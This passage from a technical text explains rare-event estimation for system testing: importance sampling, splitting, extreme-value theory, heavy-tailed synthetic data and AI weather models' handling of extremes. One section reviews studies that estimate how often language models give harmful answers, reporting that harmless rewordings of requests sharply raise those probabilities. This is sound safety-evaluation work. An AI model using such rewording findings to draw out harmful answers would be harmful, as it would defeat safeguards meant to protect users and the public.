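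$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}},$$

which depends on the expected number of failures, $NP$. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. Even then, the estimate will be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% of the time takes nearly 400 million.

### Importance sampling

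In *importance sampling*, the tester deliberately draws dangerous conditions too often and then corrects for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of a sequence of disturbances $x$ in the model, and $q(x)$ its density in the distribution the tester samples from. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$P = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\, p(x)\, dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx,$$

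so the tester can draw $x_1,\ldots,x_N$ from $q$ and compute

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

Each failure counts by its weight $p/q$. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

Take the car from the first section that fails on half of the trips on which three conditions coincide, and suppose it never fails otherwise. If the conditions coincide on one trip in a million, the tester can make them coincide in half of 1,000 simulated trips. About 250 runs then fail, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, and the estimate is

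$$\frac{250 \times 0.000002}{1{,}000} = 0.0000005,$$

or one failure in two million trips, with a standard error of about 5%. Plain sampling would need over 600 million runs to be as precise. But adding runs can't correct a wrong assumption about how often the conditions coincide.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more failures doesn't always improve the estimate. For example, a car might leave its lane when a normally distributed side wind is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about once in a million runs. If the tester centres the sampling distribution at 4.75, half of the runs fail, and about 540 runs give an error of 10%. If the centre is at 8, over 99.9% of the runs fail, but the same precision takes about 93,000 runs, because most real failures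 would happen in winds just above 4.75, which this distribution seldom produces.

Under the ideal sampling distribution, every run fails, and failures occur in the same proportions as under $p$. All weights then equal $P$, so a single run gives $P$ exactly. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing $P$.

### The cross-entropy method and splitting

The *cross-entropy method* approaches the ideal distribution in rounds. In each round, the tester draws runs from the current sampling distribution, keeps the most dangerous ones (e.g. the worst 10%), weights them by $p/q$ and fits the next distribution to them. In the side wind example, the first round draws from the original distribution, and the cutoff for the worst 10% of winds is 1.3 standard deviations. The winds above it average about 1.8, which becomes the new centre. The cutoff rises to 3.0 in the second round and 4.6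 in the third, and the fourth round reaches the real limit of 4.75. The tester then makes the final estimate with new runs.

*Multilevel splitting* doesn't need a formula for the sampling distribution. It divides the way to a failure into levels $L_1 < L_2 < \cdots < L_K$ of a danger score $S$, where $L_K$ is failure itself, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

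$$P(S \ge L_K) = P(S \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1}).$$

At each level, the tester discards the runs that don't reach it and copies the others. The tester then changes the copies at random, following the original probabilities and rejecting any change that takes a copy below the level. If 10% of runs pass each of six levels, the estimated probability of passing all six is one in a million. If the copies were independent runs, 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, would give an error of 10%. In practice the tester needs more, because copies resemble the runs they came from.

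Both methods need a score that measures how close a safe run came to failing. If danger doesn't rise before a failure, for example because a rare software bug causes it, the 10% of safe runs that came closest to failing don't help locate the failures.

### An early test on a simulated highway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a whole driving system. The team simulated about 2 km of a California highway with the car under test and five other vehicles. Neural networks trained on traffic videos imitated human drivers, and their driving style varied randomly. Driving style and the starting positions, speeds and angles together made over 400 random quantities. A run counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold.

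The table shows the estimated dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that relied mainly on lidar.

| Method | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.15 s | Below 0.19 s | Below 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14.1 | 100 ± 31.6 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |

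O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. Precision improved less. At the strictest threshold, plain sampling would have needed about 2.5 times as many runs to reach the same standard error, and at the loosest threshold there was no improvement.

The table also leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) that the method used to learn its sampling distribution. Plain sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 at the strictest threshold, half that of the cross-entropy method. In a second experiment, with a car that steered by camera images, the team used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the estimate. The method cut the standard error at the strictest threshold from 46 to 18 per million, so it saved runs even counting those used for learning.

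In that second experiment, the cross-entropy estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. The largest gap was between 190 ± 31 and 432 ± 90 per million. These differences may be due to chance, especially since the same runs count towards several thresholds. But the learned distribution may also have missed some of the ways the car could get into danger.

### When the sampler misses a failure region

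An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a car leaves its lane if the side wind exceeds four standard deviations from the left or the right. Wind this strong has a probability of about 32 in a million from each side, so the true failure rate is about 63 in a million.

Suppose the search finds only the failures with wind from the left, and the tester centres the sampling distribution there. About half of 10,000 runs fail, and the tester reports a failure rate of 32 in a million with a standard error of 2%. The estimate looks precise but is only half the true rate. If the car fails at only 3.5 standard deviations when the wind is from the right, the true rate is 264 in a million, but the tester still reports 32.

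In theory the estimator is unbiased even here. A run with a strong wind from the right would get a weight in the billions, which would correct the average, but such a run occurs less than once in a trillion draws. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because the tester calculates it only from the runs that occurred.

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result and tested it on a problem with two variables, two failure regions and probabilities as low as $4 \times 10^{-24}$. A cross-entropy method that fitted a single bell curve found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method with two bell curves did well, but a tester doesn't usually know how many regions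 there are.

One check that takes little computation is to lower the threshold until plain sampling produces enough failures to examine. If the limit in the wind example were 2.5 standard deviations, 1,000 plain runs would produce about 12 failures, roughly half of them with wind from the right. The check can still miss a failure region that exists only at high severity.

### A certified upper bound

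Arief and colleagues propose Deep-PrAE, a method that gives an upper bound on the failure probability rather than an exact estimate. The bound assumes what they call *orthogonal monotonicity*: if the system fails under some combination of severities, it also fails under any combination that is at least as severe in every respect. A safe run then implies that all milder combinations are safe. For example, if a car copes with fog at severity 3 and wind at severity 2, it also copes with fog at 2 and wind at 1.

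In the first stage, the tester uses any sampling method to collect safe and failed runs. Each safe run rules out failure in the rectangle from zero to its own severities. The tester counts everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure. This region contains all real failures and some safe combinations, so its probability is at least the probability of failure.

The region's jagged edge makes it slow to sample. The method therefore trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures and adjusts the network's cutoff until everything it labels safe lies within the rectangles. This makes the edge smoother without leaving out any failures.

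In the second stage, an optimiser finds the most likely point in the suspected failure region, excludes the part of the region that this point accounts for, and repeats the search until no part is left. Importance sampling then draws from a mixture of bell curves, one around each point, so that it covers the whole region. A poor neural network makes the upper bound on the failure probability higher than necessary, but the bound is still valid. Sampling error can still put the estimate below the true probability, but the tester can make this as unlikely as necessary by adding runs.

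The team tested Deep-PrAE on a simulated car following another vehicle for a minute, with 15 random accelerations of the vehicle in front. In one setting, the method needed about 1,000 runs and under seven minutes to determine whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for plain sampling. A standard formula controlled the car under test, so it was much simpler than a learned driving system.

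The guarantee holds only if the disturbances follow a known normal distribution, though Arief and colleagues expect the method to extend to some other distributions. It also depends on monotonicity, which is the bigger problem. A car that pulls over in dense fog but keeps driving in moderate fog may fail only in moderate fog. The method would then use its safe runs in dense fog to rule out failures that do occur, and the upper bound could be too low. Arief and colleagues describe even their own driving example as only close to monotone.

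### When no run fails

A tester who sees no failures in $n$ independent runs can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the system fails with probability $P$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-P)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. Arief and colleagues put the accident rate of human drivers at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is probably the rate of fatal accidents. To show that a car does better, a company would need about 200 million miles without such an accident.

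The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. For example, a service might fail whenever the two 1% shocks from the last section coincide. A tester who simulates the shocks as independent has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 runs. But if the shocks actually follow the t copula, the service fails in 29 of every 10,000 cases, about ten times the tester's limit.

The formula also doesn't apply to runs chosen with a search or a covering array, because those runs aren't random draws from the conditions the system meets in use.

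### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Rare failures are a practical problem for language models because people send them so many queries. A harmful answer that occurs once in a million queries would almost never appear in a test of 1,000 queries, but it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service that receives a billion queries a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for extrapolating from small tests to larger numbers of queries. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so each query has its own probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, even if a single try produces a safe one. The method estimates $p$ for each test query and uses the ten highest values to predict the highest $p$ in a larger set.

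The prediction relies on a pattern from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. For the worst queries, $-\ln(-\ln p)$ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries $n$. So each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by about the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

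The main test used queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The team based its forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. To save computing time, the team mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, although many other answers would also be harmful.

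For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

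A smaller experiment tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's full answers contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, but the probabilities were also much higher. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

These results are useful for planning but too uncertain to guarantee safety. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also note that the forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the test set. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

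### Later work on language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate $p$ for each query. It uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to harmful answers. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

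Their test of 313 harmful requests shows why such a method is needed. Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries. Importance sampling matched the estimates from these tries with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 tries produced no harmful answer, so it can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for the model Phi-4. An estimate that low could also result from the altered copy missing harmful answers that the original would give.

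Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the estimates. The team had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For the request that gave Phi-4 its tiny estimate, the worst rewrite raised the probability to 0.15%. For another request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%. A tester therefore needs estimates for many wordings of a request, even if the first wording looks safe.

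Angell and colleagues used the estimates from 30% of these rewrites to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both groups. Predicting the response to entirely new requests is probably harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harmful answers. The team tested it only on single questions to fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

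*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to the same problem. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of simple stories, not safety.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a random input makes a model choose a particular word or word fragment. They studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in models that are tiny by current standards, with one, two or four layers. Methods that searched for inputs producing the chosen word or fragment often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the internal numbers that the model uses to calculate its next word. This avoids many of the zero estimates, but the method has to approximate how the internal numbers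 are distributed, which can bias the result.

Their method did best in the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A tester deciding whether a system is safe to release may reasonably prefer the older method, but a tester comparing the benefits of two repairs needs the less biased estimate.

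## Events more extreme than the data

Importance sampling and splitting can make a rare failure common in a simulation, but only if the model of disturbances includes the conditions that cause the failure. Testers usually fit that model to past data, and a future event may be worse than anything in the data. How well a tester can simulate such an event depends on what is missing from the data.

### Rare, stronger and new events

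Suppose a town has 50 years of river level records, including one severe flood caused by rain. A future flood caused by rain might be a metre higher than that one. If a dam upstream broke, the flood would come from a mechanism that the records don't contain.

| Event | What a tester can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but recorded | Alter the recorded cases or sample them more often | There are few cases, perhaps all from one day |
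| Stronger than any recorded | Extrapolate from moderate extremes or push a simulator harder | Larger events may behave differently |
| New mechanism | Write the mechanism by hand or use a physical model that contains it | Nobody knows its probability, and nobody may think of it |

An event that occurs 50 times in the data is scarce but usable. If the cases are independent, the tester can estimate the event's frequency with a relative standard error of about 14% and make variations of the 50 records. If the cases all come from one bad day, they provide little more information than a single case.

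In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created a stronger event of a known kind by repeatedly making small changes to the initial conditions in a weather model. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and produced a storm that turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked for four other hurricanes. It does not estimate how likely the resulting scenario is, and the scenario is only as credible as the weather model is for storms of that strength.

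### Why ordinary generators miss large values

A generator is a function $G$ that turns random noise $z$, usually normally distributed, into a synthetic record. In many neural networks this function has a maximum slope $L$, so moving the noise by one unit changes the output by at most $L$. A standard result about normal noise then gives

$$P\big(G(z) - \mathbb{E}[G(z)] \ge x\big) \le e^{-x^2/(2L^2)},$$

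however many noise values the generator uses. An output more than $10L$ above the average has a probability below 2 in $10^{22}$. The generator therefore has *light tails*, meaning that the probability of large values falls extremely fast.

Many real quantities, such as financial losses, have *heavy tails*. Their probabilities fall roughly as a power of the size:

$$P(X > cx) = c^{-s}\,P(X > x).$$

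The exponent $s$ is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The table compares a normal distribution centred on zero with a power law of index 3. In both, the loss exceeds some amount $x$ on one day in 100.

| Loss exceeds | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $2x$ | 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 800 |
| $3x$ | 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 2,700 |
| $5x$ | 1 in $7 \times 10^{30}$ | 1 in 12,500 |

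A generator would need an ever steeper curve to turn normal noise into this power law. Raising the noise from 2.3 to 4.7 standard deviations would have to multiply the loss by 18, and the next 2.3 standard deviations would have to multiply it by about 100. A network can learn such a curve over the range of its training data, so its output may look heavy-tailed in a plot. Farther out, the limit on the network's slope prevents its output from growing as fast as the power law requires.

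Training makes this worse. Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) explain in *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of synthetic data for rare events, that generators tend to concentrate on typical records near the centre of the distribution. *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model* shows theoretically that existing diffusion models, which turn noise into data in many small steps, have trouble with tails in both training and generation.

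### Extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory provides a way to extrapolate without modelling the whole distribution. It uses only the *exceedances*, the records above a high threshold $u$. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which they exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

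Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy, with index $s = 1/\xi$. If $\xi$ is negative, values have a maximum. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential.

For heavy tails, the Hill estimator calculates the index from the $k$ records above the threshold:

$$\hat s = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln \frac{X_j}{u}\right)^{-1}.$$

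Suppose the five losses above a threshold of 10 are 11, 12, 14, 18 and 30. The estimated tail index is 2.2, so a loss above 10 has a chance of about 1 in 150 of also being above 100. Changing only the largest loss, from 30 to 15, would raise the index to 3.1 and reduce the chance almost ninefold, to about 1 in 1,300.

With 100 observations above the threshold and a true index of 2.5, the standard error of the estimated index is about 0.25. An error of that size changes the estimated probability of exceeding ten times the threshold by a factor of 1.8, and of exceeding 100 times the threshold by a factor of 3.2. The uncertainty grows as the extrapolation extends further beyond the data, even if the power law is exactly right.

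### Learning directions and extrapolating sizes

For a combined stress test, the tester also needs to know which stressors become extreme together. SSGEN, Gupta and Deo's generator, handles this by splitting each record into a size and a direction. For example, a record with a request surge of 6 and a staff shortage of 8, in comparable units, has a size of $\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$ and a direction of (0.6, 0.8).

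SSGEN keeps only the records whose size exceeds a threshold $t$. It trains an ordinary generative model on their directions and estimates the tail index from their sizes. To make a synthetic extreme, it draws a direction from the model and, independently, a size from a Pareto law:

$$R = t\,U^{-1/s},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $t = 10$, $s = 2.5$ and $U = 0.001$, the size is 158, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a surge of 95 with a shortage of 127. The generative model never has to produce a large number, because every direction has length one. The heavy tail comes entirely from the formula.

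The same formula gives probabilities. If 100 of 10,000 records exceed $t$, the probability of a size above $10t$ is about

$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} \times 10^{-2.5} \approx 0.00003.$$

The 10,000 records themselves would have less than a one in three chance of containing even one such event.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Gupta and Deo also prove what any generator of heavy-tailed shocks has to get right. Let $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ be the vector of shocks. Its *limiting tail measure* is

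$$\nu^*(A) = \lim_{t \to \infty} t^s\, P(\boldsymbol{\xi}/t \in A),$$

where $A$ is a set of shock combinations that stays away from zero. It describes how the probability of very large shocks is spread over different directions and sizes. If a generator preserves this measure, the ratio of its probability to the true one tends to 1 for every joint-stress event in the class the theorem covers, as the stress level rises. If it doesn't, the ratio fails to tend to 1 for at least one such event. Preserving the measure is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this first-order accuracy. Matching the tail of each shock separately isn't enough.

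The theorem assumes that the probability density of the shocks settles into the same power law in every direction, with a positive limit in each. This rules out heavy-tailed shocks that are independent or follow a Gaussian copula, because such shocks almost never reach extreme levels together. Under the Gaussian copula in the earlier example, the chance that one shock accompanies the other fell from 13% to 2% as both became rarer. SSGEN would apply the pattern among the milder shocks to the rarer ones and predict that the rarer shocks coincide several times as often as they do.

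For very large shocks, the losses also have to be roughly proportional to the shocks, so doubling a shock roughly doubles the loss.

### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold leaves few records to learn from, while a low one includes records that don't yet follow the limiting pattern. If SSGEN trains on the largest $n^{1-q}$ of $n$ records, its error is at most of the order of

$$n^{-(1-q)a} + n^{-q\gamma/s}.$$

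The first term is the error from having few records, and $a$, which is at most 1/2, measures how fast the method learns. The second term is the bias from the low threshold, and $\gamma$ measures how fast the distribution approaches its limit.

With 10,000 records and $q = 1/2$, the model trains on about 100 exceedances. If $a = 1/2$ and $\gamma = s$, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01, apart from unknown constants. Lowering the threshold to include about 460 records ($q = 1/3$) makes both terms about 0.05, which is the best balance. Gupta and Deo acknowledge that a tester with real data can't calculate this balance, because it depends on unknown properties of the tail.

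The main SSGEN experiment used simulated data on ten shocks that affect 20 firms. The team trained SSGEN on the 100 largest of 1,000 records, which again means $q = 1/3$. In the test event, all 20 firms were stressed at once, and the team estimated the loss that each firm would exceed in the worst 10% of such cases. At an event probability of 0.5%, the median error for the worst-estimated firm was about 15% with SSGEN, 25% with the stressed records alone, and 47% with a fitted t copula.

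This is a good result, but the test conditions favoured SSGEN. Gupta and Deo designed the simulated shocks to satisfy its assumptions and to have a kind of dependence that a t copula can't reproduce. An event with a probability of 0.5% occurs about five times in 1,000 records, so the result doesn't show how well SSGEN extrapolates to an unseen event. In a separate reverse stress test, SSGEN found the most plausible cause of a joint failure more accurately than the t copula, but its advantage shrank when the event became rarer. At a probability of 2%, SSGEN's squared error was 0.059 and the t copula's was 0.193. At 1%, the errors were 0.066 and 0.095.

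A preliminary version of the work tests rarer events. In *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, Gupta and Deo (2026) estimated two common measures of financial risk from 1,000 records. Value-at-Risk at the 99.9% level is the loss that a portfolio exceeds 0.1% of the time, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss in those cases. According to *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), Expected Shortfall describes the tail more fully but is much harder to estimate from little data.

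The results agree with this. At the 95% level, the median estimates of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall were both about 3% too high. At the 99.9% level, which only about one record in 1,000 exceeds, they were 9.3% and 17.1% too high, respectively. Individual estimates of Expected Shortfall at this level mostly fell between 12.8 and 37.3, so a single estimate could be about twice the true value of 18.7. Even this range is too narrow, because the team trained the generative model only once.

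The July paper also extends the method to light tails, where the size depends on the direction. The guarantee is weaker there because it covers only the logarithm of the probability. If an event's true probability is one in ten billion and the estimate is one in a billion, the logarithm is off by only 10%, but the estimate is ten times too high. The paper has no experiments with light tails.

### Other ways to produce heavy tails

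A generator can also start from heavy-tailed noise. Because the noise already contains large values, a function with a limited slope can then produce heavy-tailed output. Gu and colleagues describe HTGAN, which does this, and Pareto GAN, which estimates a tail index for each variable and builds it into the generator. Both are *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network makes records and another is trained to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) points out that Pareto GAN depends on an accurate tail index, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Pareto GAN, like SSGEN, must therefore still estimate the tail index from scarce data. SSGEN has the advantage of treating directions separately, which lets a tester inspect which shocks are likely to coincide in its output.

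Another GAN, ExGAN, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to a score of how extreme each record is. The user can then request records of a chosen rarity, such as rainfall expected in one case in 10,000.

*Tail-GAN* (Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2022) trains a generator of market prices so that a set of trading strategies has the right Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall on the synthetic data. This is possible because a scoring rule can reward correct estimates of the two measures together, though not of Expected Shortfall alone. *Tail-GAN* is therefore a sensible choice for a bank that wants to test those strategies. But matching the tail risk in the training data doesn't guarantee accurate results for much rarer events, or for a strategy very different from the ones in training.

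### A weather model that never saw a major cyclone

One direct way to test whether a model can extrapolate is to remove the strongest events from its training data and check whether it can still predict them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather in six-hour steps.

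They trained one version on all data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every snapshot in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and about a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same number of snapshots at random but kept the major cyclones. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

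The full and control versions predicted these storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In the version trained without major cyclones, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

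Most of the usual checks would have missed the problem, because the version without major cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. In a stress test, a simulator with this weakness would produce a moderate storm where it should produce a catastrophic one, and the system under test might pass for that reason.

The model's training data still included examples of low pressure from strong storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because such storms form differently and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. Training on strong tropical cyclones from other regions did help. Versions trained without the major cyclones of only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, predicted strengthening in that region much better than the version trained without any major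 cyclones. For three of 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that region's major cyclones did about as well as the full version.

### Record heat and newer models

Newer weather models may extrapolate better. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with the leading physics-based ensemble on 2022 weather that broke local records set between 1979 and 2021. All of them forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. The AI systems scored better for record heat and cold at almost every lead time, including when the record was broken by a large margin. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and the lead time grew. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models forecast record heat better in all regions, and weather station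 measurements confirmed this.

Earlier work found that AI models underestimate records, but it used models that give a single forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues explain that this proves less than it seems to, because even the best forecast of the average will be too low on days that turn out to be extreme. If tomorrow has a 10% chance of 45 °C and a 90% chance of 35 °C, the best forecast of the average is 36 °C, but a tester who looks only at the extreme days will find it 9 degrees too low. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise finds that the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends strongly on the score, because different scores penalise missed events and false alarms differently.

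This objection doesn't explain the cyclone results. FourCastNet does give single forecasts, but so did the control version, which had the same training method and did much better. The two sets of results are compatible if they use "unprecedented" in different senses. A temperature that is a record in one town may be ordinary in a hotter one, and global training data includes examples from there. The cyclone experiment, by contrast, removed the strongest tropical storms worldwide from the training data.

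For cyclones, even new models are better at predicting where a storm goes than how strong it gets. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that an AI model called FGN predicted locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times. This makes sense, since a storm's path depends largely on large-scale winds that are not rare. Repeating the removal experiment with this newer type of model would be useful.

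### When larger events behave differently

SSGEN and the other extrapolation methods assume that more extreme events resemble moderate ones. This assumption failed in San Francisco's blackout. Waymo's cars had handled smaller outages, and data from those would have suggested that they could manage a larger one.

Part of the reason was a *capacity limit*. The 20 operators in the earlier example kept up until requests exceeded 2,400 an hour, so a generator trained on waiting times from quieter days would learn only from short waits. The tester should therefore extrapolate the number of requests and use a simulation of the queue to calculate the waiting times.

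SSGEN also generates shocks first and calculates the losses afterwards, and Gupta and Deo show that fixed capital reserves stop mattering as shocks become very large. But the shocks may have to be far larger than those of interest before this holds. If a firm bears every loss above a reserve of 100, a shock of 2,000 costs it 1,900, close to what the proportional rule predicts, but a shock of 200 costs it 100, only half of what the rule predicts. The rule fails completely when losses have an upper limit. A fleet of 800 cars can't have more than 800 waiting, and a blackout can't affect more than the whole city, though a power law would sometimes generate a larger one.

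A *change of regime* can also make large events worse than one would expect from moderate ones. In Gupta and Deo's fire-sale example, each dollar of loss causes a fixed further loss $b$, so doubling the initial loss doubles the total. But if a larger loss scares off buyers and raises $b$ from 0.5 to 0.8, an initial loss of 20 million grows to 100 million instead of 40 million.

Sometimes a rare second cause produces most of the largest events. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 power cuts have ordinary causes and a tail index of 4, while one in 1,000 results from an earthquake and has a tail index of 2, with the same minimum size for both. A cut at least 100 times the minimum size is then about 11 times as likely as it would be from ordinary causes alone. Yet 1,000 records would contain only about one cut from an earthquake, and probably not a large one.

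This example even satisfies the theorem's assumption about the tail, because the heavier tail eventually dominates. It dominates only for cuts larger than about 32 times the minimum size, which two in a million are. Gupta and Deo recommend checking that the estimated sizes and directions stay stable as the threshold rises, and they warn that SSGEN may fail if the mechanism changes with the level. The check is worth doing, but in this example the estimates would look stable at every threshold that 1,000 records allow.

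Extrapolating from accidents is unreliable when a system has adversaries. A car's camera and radar may almost never fail together by chance, but an attacker who can jam both will do so every time. Past accident rates are a poor guide to such attacks, so the tester should instead determine which attacks are possible with given resources and search for the most damaging one. Attackers may also change their methods after a repair, so the tester has to repeat the search.

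*Human responses* can make an extreme event more or less severe. People may wait through a short delay but call repeatedly during a long one, which adds to the queue. Operators may step in and limit the damage, as Waymo did when it suspended its service. Data from smaller events may contain neither response. A simulation can include both as explicit rules, and the tester can then vary the point at which people change their behavior.

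### Missing mechanisms

If neither the data nor the simulator contains the mechanism that causes an event, running the simulator longer or with more severe settings won't produce that event. For example, a driving simulator that doesn't model remote assistants will never show a queue of vehicles waiting for their help, even if every traffic signal in the simulated city is dark.

Sun and colleagues considered physics-based models the most promising source of strong synthetic cyclones, because these models follow physical laws that also hold for stronger storms. A fast AI model could identify which runs of a slower physical model are heading towards an extreme, so that most of the computing time goes to those. The simulated storms could then be added to the AI model's training data, though it is still unclear how to place them in realistic global weather without causing errors elsewhere. Sun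 and colleagues were more doubtful about using generative AI to create the storms, because nobody had yet shown that it could produce physically realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

Systems that involve people and organisations often have no physical model, so the tester has to write rules based on expert judgement. It helps to look first for similar events elsewhere, just as FourCastNet learned about strong cyclones in one ocean from those in another. A robotaxi company in a city that has never had a large blackout can learn from San Francisco's if its cars also depend on a shared staff for help. If they don't, the queue for help in San Francisco is a poor guide, and the company would do better to study what its cars do share, such as a phone network or a charging depot.

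## Checking that the data and the simulator resemble reality

*Fidelity* is how closely synthetic data or a simulator resembles its real counterpart in specified respects. Testers have to specify them because no imitation is accurate in every respect. For example, artificial fog may have the right colour but remove too little contrast, which makes pedestrians easier to detect than in real fog.

### Single variables, correlations and joint tails

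The simplest check compares real and synthetic data one variable at a time. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{synthetic}}(x)\right|,$$

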